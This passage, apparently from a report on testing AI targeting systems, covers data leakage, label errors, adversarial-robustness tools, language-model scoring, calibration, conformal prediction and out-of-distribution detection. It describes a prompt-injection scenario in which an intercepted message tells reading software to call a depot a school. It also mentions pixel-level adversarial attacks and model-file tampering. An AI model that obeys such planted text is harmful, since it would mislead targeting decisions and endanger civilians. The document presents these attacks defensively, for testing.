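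Comparing hashes won't reveal that two different photographs show the same launcher. DataEval can look for such pairs by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to summarise images. This works only if the network distinguishes the objects relevant to the test. A network trained on holiday photographs might give nearly the same embedding to every grey vehicle seen from above. It is safer to divide the data by vehicle, site and flight before training, so that no launcher appears in both the training and test sets.

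Testers also need access to both the training images and the test images. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Pentagon may have no access to a company's training data and may be unable to share its own sensitive images. A contractor could share hashes of its training images instead of the images themselves. Testers could use these to find copies, but not different photographs of the same vehicle.

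Information about the test images can leak into training even if none of them is copied into the training set. DataEval's *Data Leakage* gives the example of principal component analysis, a method that reduces images to their main patterns of variation. If the contractor calculates those patterns from all the images before separating the test set, the patterns will contain information about the test images. A search for copies would not reveal this, so testers have to read the code, a step that Smith and colleagues recommend for an independent assessment.

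### Wrong labels

A wrong label in the test set can make a correct answer count as an error or an error count as correct. If 5% of the labels in a two-category test are wrong at random, a perfect classifier scores 95%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%.

DataEval searches for doubtful labels by comparing embeddings:

score = average distance to the nearest images with the same label / average distance to the nearest images with other labels

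By default, the software uses up to 50 neighbours in each group. Suppose an image labelled "civilian truck" is on average 6 units from its nearest civilian trucks and 4 from its nearest images of anything else. Its score is 6/4, or 1.5, and the software flags every image that scores 1 or more. It then suggests another label if that label wins a vote among the neighbours with at least 40% of the vote. It also ranks all the images by score so people can check the most doubtful first.

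An inflatable decoy labeled "launcher" would probably pass, because it looks like the real launchers around it. Only evidence from outside the image, such as a report from someone who visited the site, can correct that label. A real launcher under a net may be flagged because it looks unusual. The list therefore shows people which labels to review, and nobody should use it to change labels automatically.

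CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a presentation on the suite, also lists RealLabel, which uses a model's outputs to find possible label errors. Outside the suite, Cleanlab's *Datalab* finds possible label errors in much the same way and also searches for near-duplicates. Using a model's outputs to find label errors can bias the test result if the model is the classifier under test. Testers who recheck only the labels that differ from its outputs will correct the errors that lowered its score but miss those that raised it. They should also recheck a random sample of the labels that match its outputs.

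### Missing conditions

A test set can have correct labels and no duplicate images but still lack the conditions that matter. Testers can start by counting images of each vehicle type by season, time of day, terrain and sensor. If 190 of 200 launchers stand on bright sand, the classifier may have learned to recognise sand. DataEval's bias tools search for such correlations, according to OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, a guide to software that runs several of the suite's tools. The bias tools can't find correlations with unrecorded factors, such as which crew flew the drone.

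DataEval also flags images with unusual brightness, sharpness, size and other properties. One of its methods uses the z-score, the number of standard deviations between an image's value and the average, and usually flags images with a score above 3. This can fail when there are many bad frames. For example, a tenth of the frames might be black, while the brightness of the rest is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The black frames would lower the average and widen the spread so much that their z-score would be only 2.7. DataEval's modified z-score uses medians, which the black frames hardly affect, so it flags them easily.

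An unusual image may come from a broken sensor or show a rare condition that the test needs to include. DataEval's documentation says that its statistics can't distinguish the two cases, but OpenTeams' *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial* includes a step that removes bounding boxes with outlying statistics. On a test set, that step could remove the smallest and darkest vehicles, which would make the test easier and raise the score. Testers should look at every image they remove and report the number.

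To compare the test set with the intended theatre, testers need a sample of images from there, though not labels. DataEval has a function for this based on a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects every image's embedding. If R of the links join a test image to a theatre image, with m test images and n theatre images, then:

divergence = 1 − R × (m + n) / (2 × m × n)

With 500 images of each kind, thoroughly mixed sets would have about 500 such links and a divergence near 0. If only 100 links cross between the sets, the divergence is 0.8, so most of the test images look unlike the mountains. The divergence doesn't measure how much accuracy the classifier will lose, because the sets might differ in rock colour, which may not affect the classifier. If drones have so far filmed only the valleys, a low divergence shows only that the test images resemble the valleys.

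DataEval can also estimate a dataset's irreducible error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on those images. If army and civilian trucks look so alike at the camera's resolution that the estimate is 4%, a classifier can't meet a 99% accuracy requirement without a better camera or coarser categories.

### The tools that run the classifier

JATIC tests models only, and CDAO chose classification and object detection in images as its first subjects. Its reasons were that many programmes can use the same model tests, and that testing a complete system takes knowledge of the particular mission. These are its main tools:

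| Tool | What testers supply | What they get | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAITE | A model, a dataset, a measure and any changes to the images, each in a standard format | A score, by the same procedure for every model | Whether the data and the measure suit the mission |
| DataEval | Images, labels, embeddings, recording conditions | Lists of suspect images and labels, estimates of bias and shift | Labels that are wrong but look right |
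| NRTK | Images and settings for sensor or weather | Altered images for the next test | Effects that its simulation omits |
| HEART | A model, images and limits on the attack | Altered images that may fool the model | Attacks that nobody tried |
| XAITK-Saliency | A model and an image | A map of the areas that affected the output | Whether the output is correct |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory built MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) because separately developed test tools rarely work together without extra code, which may be fragile. Its standard formats let testers replace the contractor's classifier with a competitor's and repeat the same test. They still have to check what the data mean. For example, if the dataset uses category 3 for civilian trucks and the model uses it for launchers, the program may run without an error and produce a meaningless score.

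The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware, alters images to look as they might have if taken with a different sensor or in different conditions. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how testers can pass these changes to MAITE and measure the model on each version. To test the launcher classifier at twice the height, NRTK would have to shrink a truck 40 pixels long to about 20 and add the further blur caused by the extra air and the camera's vibration.

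*Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes HEART as a version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's library of attacks and defences, for military uses such as drones and surveillance. In a typical attack, the software uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which small pixel changes would most reduce the score of the correct label, makes those changes, and repeats the process. This kind of attack can fail even when the model is still vulnerable. For example, if the classifier first rounds its pixel values, the calculation may no longer find useful changes, while an attack that tries many changes still succeeds. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the limits they set.

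These results apply only to the version of the model tested. Smith and colleagues warn that an attacker could replace the saved model file or change part of it. They suggest testing in a software container, which reproduces the working system so that testers can change the code without damaging the original. Testers can also record a cryptographic hash of the model and its settings so that the force can check before each mission that the installed files match the tested ones.

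### Can explanation maps mislead?

XAITK-Saliency, also from Kitware, shows which parts of an image affected a model's output. Some of its methods use the model's internal numbers, while others only need to run the model repeatedly. A simple method of the second kind hides one patch of the image at a time:

importance of a patch = score for the full image − score with the patch hidden

If the "launcher" score falls from 0.92 to 0.35 when a grey square hides the launch tube, that patch has an importance of 0.57. If hiding a piece of road lowers the score to 0.90, the road's importance is 0.02. The software colours each patch of the image by its importance.

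Critics object that such maps can look convincing even when the label is wrong. If the classifier calls the baker's van a military truck, the map may highlight the wheels and cargo box, just as it would for a real military truck. A reviewer may correctly conclude that the software used the relevant parts of the image, but miss that it misidentified the vehicle.

The objection holds when testers use one map to decide whether a label is correct, but it is weaker when they use many maps to find faults in a model. If the maps highlight the ground beside the vehicle in 80 of 200 launcher images, testers have good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the background. They can test this by pasting the same launchers onto other backgrounds.

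The maps also need testing. One test replaces the model's weights with random values and redraws the maps. If the maps hardly change, they show the outlines in the picture rather than what the model learned. Another test hides the areas marked as most important and checks that the score falls further than when random areas of the same size are hidden. However, covering an area with a grey square makes the image unfamiliar to the model, which may lower the score by itself.

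If a force wants to show maps to reviewers, it should test how the maps affect their judgments. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones without maps, but 95% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones with them. The maps have then made reviewers more trusting but worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones, so the force should not show them.

### Who uses the suite

The suite is still active. Version 1.1.0 of DataEval's documentation came out on 23 August 2026 and acknowledges a CDAO contract (DataEval, 2026). CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* lists JATIC among the resources for military programmes. DataEval, NRTK and XAITK-Saliency are open source, so anyone can inspect and run them, but in 2024 the programme's own site required an email address from the US government, the military or certain federally funded research centres.

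It is much less clear who uses the tools on real targeting models, because the public documents don't name a targeting programme that has adopted the suite or connect the suite to Maven. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, a developer of the suite, describes military testing as fragmented, with programmes building their own tools, and says the goal is to make the suite broadly available across the department.

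No published study seems to have measured whether testers find more faults with the suite than without it. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, advertised a project to evaluate the tools' usability and relevance, but its results don't appear to be public. Researchers could measure the difference fairly simply by planting 100 copied images, 100 wrong labels and a known bias in a dataset, giving it to testers with and without the tools, and counting what each group found.

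### The 2024 frameworks

CDAO published four frameworks in May 2024 for determining which qualities matter (CDAO, 2024). The tools don't determine this themselves. One framework covers models. Another covers systems integration, which includes whether the model works with the software around it. A third covers human systems integration, which includes whether the system helps people make informed decisions. The last covers operational testing, which means representative missions against realistic adversaries. JATIC mainly supports the model framework, so a classifier can pass every JATIC test before anyone has tried it inside a targeting platform.

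Under the model framework, testers evaluate and document models and data across several dimensions of performance. They agree much more on how to measure some dimensions than others. They can measure accuracy with precision and recall, and calibration by comparing the model's stated confidence with its share of correct answers. They can also measure robustness to weather or attack once someone specifies the weather or the attacker. Explainability has no comparable accepted measure, because a good explanation depends on who reads it and what they have to decide. Fairness has several measures that can conflict, and someone has to decide which groups to compare. For a targeting model, one useful comparison is between the false-positive rates for civilian vehicles common in different communities.

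The UK Government's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* is a broader document for the public sector that covers testing from planning to monitoring after deployment. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) announced the document, which has 11 principles and covers quality attributes such as fairness, explainability, robustness, autonomy and evolution. It is guidance for government in general, not a software suite, so it wouldn't provide testers with tools such as a simulated infrared camera.

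Drawing on its own work, CDAO advises testers to keep revising their measures, because the first ones will be wrong for the system. This seems to conflict with good statistical practice, since a programme that revises a measure after seeing a bad result can turn a failure into a pass. Testers can meet both concerns by revising measures between tests, keeping the old ones for comparison, and saving some unused data for the next test. CDAO also recommends saving data, because testers will almost certainly divide it badly the first time.

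### Combining simulation, recorded images and field trials

The testers now have results from simulated and recorded images, and a field trial will add more. Simulation covers the most conditions but is the least realistic. Recorded images are real but don't change when an opponent or an operator reacts. A field trial includes those reactions but is expensive and may have only a few dozen targets.

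Seif and colleagues point out that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work in different organisations and test with different aims and levels of realism, so their results may be hard to combine. They argue for a single body of evidence that grows throughout development, and give the example of a system that detects enemy targets.

Averaging all the results would be a mistake. If a classifier finds 84% of 2,000 simulated launchers and 70% of 40 real ones, the average is almost exactly the simulated figure. It is better to use the real launchers to correct the simulation. Testers recreate each field case in the simulator and calculate:

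estimated field recall = recall in all simulations + (recall in the field − recall in the simulated copies of the field cases)

Suppose the classifier finds 28 of the 40 launchers in the field (70%) and 33 of their simulated copies (82.5%). The estimate is 84% + 70% − 82.5% = 71.5%. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of:

variance of the simulated results / number of simulations + variance of the differences / number of field cases

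Suppose the simulator shows the classifier finding six launchers that it missed in the field, and missing one that it found. The standard error is then about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the field trial alone. The 2,000 simulations therefore reduce the error about as much as testing 12 more real launchers would. If the simulator's results were unrelated to the field results, the standard error would rise to about 9.4 points, and testers would do better to use the field trial alone. The method also assumes that the 40 field cases are a fair sample of the conditions in the 2,000 simulations, so it can't correct the simulated results for snow if nobody held a field trial in snow.

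The Department of Defense's guidebook for autonomous systems recommends live, virtual and constructive testing. Live tests use real people and equipment, virtual tests put real people in a simulation, and constructive tests simulate the people too. The guidebook does not cover decision aids, but the method suits them well. Before a test with real targets, analysts can work at their usual screens on simulated video in which the testers know what every vehicle is.

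Some evidence, such as a code review or a successful attack, doesn't fit into a formula. The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which are written arguments that break a claim into smaller claims and link each to its evidence. For example, the claim "The classifier is good enough to direct surveillance in these mountains" might depend on claims about recall, false positives, copied images and the security of the model file. Breaking a claim down makes gaps visible, but someone who didn't write the argument should try to refute it.

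### Testing the language model

Testers can count a classifier's right and wrong answers because it chooses from a fixed list. Scoring a language model that summarises a target file is harder, because many answers can be acceptable and a single answer can be partly right. The Pentagon also has less software for testing language models. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) tried out common test software on two cases, one of which was language models, but called for further study of metrics, datasets and ways to balance tasks with possibly competing objectives. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes MAGNET, a toolkit for generative AI, as still in development.

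An old way to score summaries is to count the words they share with a summary written by an expert. If the expert writes "the truck is not a military vehicle" and the model writes "the truck is a military vehicle", all six of the model's words appear among the expert's seven. The model's summary therefore gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92%, even though it misidentifies the truck as a military vehicle, a critical error in targeting.

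A better method is to divide the summary into separate claims and check each against the source reports:

support = claims that the sources support / all claims in the summary

coverage = important facts in the summary / all important facts in the sources

Experts list the important facts before they see the summary. If 11 of the summary's 12 claims have support and it contains eight of the ten important facts, support is 92% and coverage is 80%. Testers need to count critical errors separately, because one of the two missing facts might be that the army sold the truck to a farmer.

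People may disagree about what the sources support, so two of them should grade the same sample. Raw agreement can look better than it is. If each grader approves 95% of the claims, they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders actually agree on 92% of the claims, kappa is only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their instructions then need to be revised before anyone relies on the grades. Testers sometimes use a second language model as the grader because it is cheaper, but they have to check its grades against people's in the same way, since it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

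Rankings need measures that take order into account. Suppose experts rank five targets A, B, C, D, E and give them values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A common measure, discounted cumulative gain, gives more weight to the top of the list:

gain = sum of (value of the target in each position / log₂(position + 1))

Testers divide the result by the gain of the experts' own order. A list that swaps A and B scores 95.0%, while one that swaps D and E scores 99.4%, although each gets one pair wrong. Adding a hospital to the bottom of the list would not lower the score if the hospital has a value of 0, so testers have to count any protected or nonexistent objects on the list separately. They should also enter the same candidates in a different order and check that the ranking stays the same.

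A drafted justification is harder to score, because a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion. Testers can prepare pairs of files that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether a drone saw soldiers load missiles onto a truck or farmers load grain, and check that the drafts reach different conclusions. In other pairs, only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the village's name, and the conclusion should stay the same. Testers can also ask for a justification when the file doesn't support an attack, and count how often the model invents one instead of reporting that the evidence is missing.

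The language model needs its own tests against deception, since it reads text that an enemy may have written. An intercepted message could contain a sentence instructing any software that reads it to describe a depot as a school. HEART's pixel changes don't test for this, so testers have to plant such sentences in the files and see whether the summaries change.

The same model can write different drafts from one file, so testers should run each case several times and report the worst result as well as the average. They should also keep the cases secret and save them for reuse. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, a saved set of cases would have let testers compare it with the new models on the same files. The scores would still cover only the drafts, and CDAO's testers found that generative AI makes it even more important to evaluate people and software together, since an officer may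 approve a bad target because the draft reads well.

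## Automatic checks on a single output during operations

A classifier that is 95% accurate in tests will still mislabel some objects in use, and the test score doesn't show which ones. Before a person relies on an output, software can correct its confidence score, withhold a doubtful label, list other possible labels, compare the image with the training data, or compare the outputs of several models. The correct label isn't known at that point, so each check looks for a sign that often accompanies errors, and it misses errors that lack that sign.

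### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers measure this by sorting outputs on labelled images into bins by confidence. Suppose 200 outputs have a stated confidence of 90%, and 150 of them are correct. The model was right 75% of the time in this bin, so the gap is 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with more weight for bins that contain more outputs:

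ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|

In a test with 1,000 outputs, this bin adds 200/1,000 × 15 = 3 points to the ECE, so the total is only 3 points if the other 800 outputs are perfectly calibrated. But a target list may consist mostly of outputs from the 90% bin, so testers should report the gap for high-confidence outputs separately. In the Air Force test of a missile-finding program, the gap was about 65 points.

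Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE also depends on how testers choose the bins and is unreliable with small test sets. And a model can have a low ECE without being useful. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a program that gives every vehicle a 1% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but can't tell launchers from other vehicles.

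Engineers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the model. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax function turns them into confidence values. The raw scores of 6, 3 and 1 that gave 95% confidence in "tank" give only 77% when T is 2. The label stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. Engineers choose the value of T that best fits the results on a separate set of labelled images.

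This correction is fitted to the model's overconfidence on those images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested it under changed conditions. The study used 16 image models to classify scenes in four sets of satellite and aerial images, fitted T on 400 clear images from each set, and then added simulated cloud. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the models originally trained on satellite or aerial imagery, the ECE at that level was 40.0 points without temperature scaling and 40.3 with it. The clouds were artificial and the task was not vehicle recognition, so the size of the drop may not carry over to targeting. But a fixed T in a targeting system would also be unable to adjust to cloud that was absent when engineers chose it.

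A model that is well calibrated on clear images may be among the worst calibrated under cloud. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 models by expected calibration error (ECE) on clear images and again under cloud, the two rankings had almost nothing in common. A force therefore can't use a test in good weather to choose the model whose confidence scores will be most trustworthy under cloud.

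Roschewitz and colleagues used 420 models to study calibration under real changes in conditions, such as new medical scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Recalibration worked better under these changes when the calibration images included a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures. But methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under familiar ones. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different type of final layer, which roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

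A change in the base rate can ruin calibration even if the images look the same. If half the vehicles in the calibration set are launchers, a correct confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher. In a province where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the same image gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Engineers can correct for this only if they know the new base rate.

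### Abstention

With abstention, the system gives no label when its confidence is below a threshold, and the case goes to a person or another sensor. Testers choose the threshold by ranking test outputs by confidence, removing the least confident ones step by step, and calculating the error rate among the rest. This gives a curve of error against the share of cases answered. With invented results for one classifier on 1,000 clear and 1,000 hazy images:

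| Cases answered | Errors, clear images | Error rate | Errors, hazy images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 400 | 40% |
| 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 358 | 39.8% |
| 700 | 25 | 3.6% | 274 | 39.1% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 190 | 38% |

On clear images, refusing 300 cases removes three quarters of the errors. In haze, refusing even half the cases hardly lowers the error rate among the rest, because wrong labels get about the same confidence scores as right ones.

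The real curves in Lehmann and colleagues' study flattened similarly. Rejecting the least confident tenth of cases improved accuracy on the rest when images were clear, but the improvement shrank towards zero as conditions worsened. Under heavy sensor noise, three of the models were slightly less accurate on the remaining cases than on the full set. Across all the simulated disturbances, at least 9.9% of images received a wrong label with more than 90% confidence, so a 90% confidence threshold would have let all of these errors through.

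The choice of score also affects the ranking. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, propose comparing the two most likely labels:

score = (highest confidence − second-highest confidence) / highest confidence

If the model gives "truck" 60% and the runner-up 30%, the score is 0.5. If the runner-up has only 5%, the score is 0.92. In tests on tables of data rather than images, removing cases with low scores raised accuracy. The formula can't detect false confidence, because an overconfident model gets high scores for its mistakes. Lassance and De Bock therefore recommend calibrating the model first.

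Abstention also creates work. If a system examines 10,000 vehicles and declines to label 30% of them, someone has to check those 3,000. A short-staffed unit may lower the threshold until the queue is manageable, and then how many doubtful labels get through depends on how many analysts are on duty.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. For a 10% error target and 500 labelled calibration images that engineers did not use for training, it works as follows:

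1. For each calibration image, calculate a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the true label. A high score means that the model gave the truth little weight.
2. Rank the 500 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 501 by 0.9, which gives 450.9, and round up. The 451st smallest score is the cut-off.
4. For a new image, calculate 1 minus the confidence for every possible label, and return all labels at or below the cut-off.

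If the cut-off is 0.80, the set contains every label with at least 20% confidence. An image scored 55% "truck", 30% "launcher", 10% "tank" and 5% "car" gets the set "truck or launcher". A clearer image scored 97% "truck" gets only "truck".

The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to fall in any of 501 positions among the calibration scores. The chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, just over 90%. The set therefore contains the true label with at least 90% probability however poor the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

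This guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) calls this the sole assumption, but wartime conditions can easily violate it. If haze lowers the model's confidence in true labels so much that only 70% of them meet the cut-off, the sets will contain the true label only 70% of the time, and nothing on the screen will show the drop.

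Even without a shift, the 90% coverage is an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the coverage with any one set will be somewhat higher or lower, and describes 1,000 calibration images as enough for most purposes. With 500 images, the true coverage will usually be between 87% and 93%.

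The average can also hide poor coverage of a rare class. If 95% of vehicles are trucks and 5% are launchers, and the sets include the true label for 94% of trucks but only 14% of launchers, overall coverage is still 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports this problem in classifying photographs of 1,081 plant species. With a coverage target of 90%, the sets contained 1.57 species on average, but for 421 species they included the true label less than half the time.

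Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for each class, which guarantees that the set includes the correct class 90% of the time for every class. In the plant study, no species fell below 50% with this method, but the average set grew to 780 species, too many for anyone to check, because there were too few calibration images. With a 10% error target, a class needs at least nine calibration images, and a class with fewer has to go into every set. If a force had only eight calibration images of a new enemy launcher, the system would list "launcher" as a possibility for every vehicle.

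Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that divides the confidence in each label by how common the label is. If launchers make up 1% of the training images and trucks 60%, a 5% confidence in "launcher" then counts for more than an 80% confidence in "truck". On the plant photographs, this raised the average set size only to 2.57 and reduced the number of species with coverage below 50% from 421 to 180. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees the average coverage over classes, with each class counting equally, but coverage of one class in ten can still be poor if coverage of the other nine is good.

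For targeting, the most serious problem may be that forces act only on selected outputs. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage among selected cases can be much lower than the stated rate. For example, a force might examine 10,000 vehicles, including 100 launchers, and list only those whose prediction set is "launcher" alone. At 90% coverage, about 1,000 sets can lack the true label. If 400 of these are civilian trucks with the set "launcher", and 60 real launchers get the same set, 87% of the 460 vehicles on the list are civilian trucks, even though the coverage guarantee holds across all 10,000.

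Conformal prediction can also give a margin of error for the position of a detector's box, as *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes. The margin helps when someone takes coordinates from the box, but not when the detector has missed a vehicle.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If an object's true category isn't on the model's list, no set of labels the model outputs can include it. Tests for unfamiliar inputs are therefore meant to flag images unlike those the model was trained on, whether the kind of object or the conditions are new.

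An energy score uses information that softmax discards. It depends on how large the raw scores are, as well as on the differences between them:

energy = −T × ln(exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

Raw scores of 6, 3 and 1 give 95% confidence in the first label, and so do raw scores of 3, 0 and −2. With T = 1, the energy is −6.1 for the first set and −3.1 for the second. The higher energy suggests that the image only weakly resembles any known class. *Face-trace* (2026), a study of computer-generated faces, sets the energy threshold so that the software rejects 5% of images from known classes. This requires no unfamiliar images, but the 5% is a false alarm rate and does not measure how many unknown objects the software will catch. For example, the software would still accept a combine harvester as a tank if its raw scores were 6, 3 and 1, with "tank" as the first label.

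Distance methods compare inputs by their embeddings. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which identifies drones by their radio signals, uses the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a signal is from the average of a class, relative to how much the class usually varies in that direction. A difference of six units therefore counts as a greater distance where known drones typically differ by two units than where they differ by ten. The software rejects a signal if its distance from the nearest class is more than three standard deviations above the average for that class's members.

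A test on radar images by US Navy and Air Force laboratories gives a good idea of how much such a check can achieve. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated images of ten vehicle types with heavy added noise. Their check measured the distance from each new image to its nearest neighbour among training-like images, with the threshold set to flag about 1% of familiar images. The ranges cover four networks:

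| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same added noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar, similar viewing angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar, much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The check rejected every photograph and every image of pure noise, so it could catch a wrong file or a broken sensor. It was much worse at detecting mislabeled vehicles. On the real radar images from similar angles, the least accurate of the four networks made 417 errors. The check flagged 194 of them and also flagged 212 correct labels. Across the four networks, between 8% and 24% of the real images that passed the check had wrong labels.

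Rainey and colleagues conclude that their check is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy. An image can be unfamiliar in a harmless way, for example because its background is smoother than in the training images. The network can also misclassify a familiar-looking image if two types of truck resemble each other. At the steep angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate.

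The choice of model can make distances less informative. Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud, blur and noise changed the embeddings of models trained on satellite imagery less than those of models trained on everyday photographs, although both lost about as much accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply but the embeddings barely change, a distance check has little to detect. Lehmann and colleagues still consider embeddings a more promising basis for abstention than confidence, but they haven't tested this.

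Open-set recognition trains or adapts a classifier to reject objects outside its known classes. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trains a classifier on seven of the ten vehicle types in the MSTAR radar images and uses the other three as unknowns. Methods that rejected the unknown types more accurately also tended to identify the known ones more accurately, so improving the basic classifier may help with both. But all ten types come from the same radar collection, so the test doesn't show whether a model can reject a new vehicle in new conditions.

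*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022), which covers thermal and visible images, scores the rejection of unknown objects by the area under the ROC curve. This measure doesn't show how many unknown objects would still get a military label at the threshold a force uses.

An opponent can make rejection harder by jamming the radar. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JointHRRP-Net* that earlier tests of rejection mostly used fairly clean signals. They simulated up to four kinds of jamming at once and report that their model could still help separate unknown targets from known ones. Real jammers that adapt to the radar would be a harder test.

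### Agreement among models or frames

If three models all call a vehicle a military truck, their agreement is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Three models that are each wrong on 10% of images would all be wrong on 0.1% if their errors were independent. With only two possible labels, about one unanimous answer in 700 would then be wrong.

Now suppose all three models learned from the same photographs, in which every military truck had a canvas cover and no civilian truck did. If 8% of the images processed during operations show civilian trucks with canvas covers, all three models may get them wrong. In that case, even if the rest of their errors are independent, about 1 in 12 unanimous answers is wrong, although each model's error rate is still 10%.

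Models from different companies can share this weakness if they learned from the same public images or started from the same pretrained network. Testers can measure the overlap by counting the test images that both models get wrong. If each model is wrong on 10% of images and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, agreement between them adds little assurance. Testers should repeat the count in fog and at steep angles, since both models may well fail in the same conditions.

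Research on ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, gives mixed results. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration under real changes in conditions, especially when engineers calibrated each model before averaging. Lehmann and colleagues averaged the outputs of five versions of a model's final layer, trained on the same data from different random starting points. This helped somewhat under moderate cloud but left large errors, and under the heaviest cloud it increased one model's ECE by 2.7 points. The five versions shared all their other layers, which limited how much they could differ. All members of an ensemble can also make the same mistake, even if the ensemble is well calibrated on average.

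Matching labels on nearly identical video frames add little evidence that the label is correct, because the frames aren't independent. A view from the other side of a vehicle adds more, and an infrared image may add still more.

It makes sense to stop an output when two models label the same vehicle differently, because at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since both models could be wrong, so it doesn't make sense to approve an output just because they agree.

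### Can the checks stop a confident error?

The checks differ in the errors they can catch:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Confidence that is too high on average in tested conditions | Which of the confident outputs are wrong |
| Abstention | Errors with low confidence | Errors with high confidence |
| Conformal prediction | Cases in which several known labels remain plausible | Unknown objects, and many errors in rare classes or selected cases |
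| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Images very unlike the training data | Wrong labels on familiar-looking images |
| Agreement | Mistakes that only some models or views make | Mistakes that all of them share |

A confident error can pass all of these checks. Suppose a model labels a baker's canvas-covered van a military truck with 97% confidence. Even if the model is well calibrated, about 3% of labels at that confidence are wrong, and this is one of them. The confidence is above any reasonable threshold for abstention, and the conformal set contains only "military truck". The image looks like many training images of military trucks, so its distance and energy scores are normal. Two other models trained on similar images give the same label.

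Running all the checks together gives less protection than it might seem to, because they rely on the same image and often on the same training data. It also rejects more correct outputs. If four checks each wrongly reject 5% of correct labels, and their errors are independent, together they reject 19%. Testers should run the combined checks on wrong labels that have high confidence and count how many the checks stop. To catch the error with the van, a force probably needs information from outside the image, such as a separate intelligence report of a baker's van at that address.

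### Fielded systems and research

The published evidence for these checks comes from research rather than from targeting systems in use. Rainey and colleagues work for the US armed forces, but they tested their method on public radar images. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) applied calibration and prediction sets to radar target recognition with unknown classes, using little measured data. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) tested conformal prediction on aerial images of varied events with few labelled examples. Armed forces may well use such checks without publishing them.

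Accounts of systems in use describe simpler features. Maven's users, for example, validate labels, which is a human check. Scores like those reported for Lavender could let the software abstain, but only if someone has measured how often outputs at each score level are correct and the software withholds low-scoring cases instead of ranking them last.

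## Checking the intelligence records behind a target

A report that could prevent a strike on the baker's van has to come from a file, and files go out of date. Tests of a classifier don't reveal these errors, because all its labels can be correct even when other information on the user's screen is wrong.

Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the army gave it to the town three years ago and it is now a clinic. A detector correctly labels it "building" in today's image. Fusion software looks up the coordinates and attaches the entry "barracks", as its designers intended. Ranking software moves the building up the list because the commander asked for barracks. The clinic is now on the target list even though each component would pass its own test.

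Fixed sites are more prone to this error than vehicles because someone has to find a truck again each time, while a headquarters can stay in a database for decades under a description that one person entered once.

### The school in Minab

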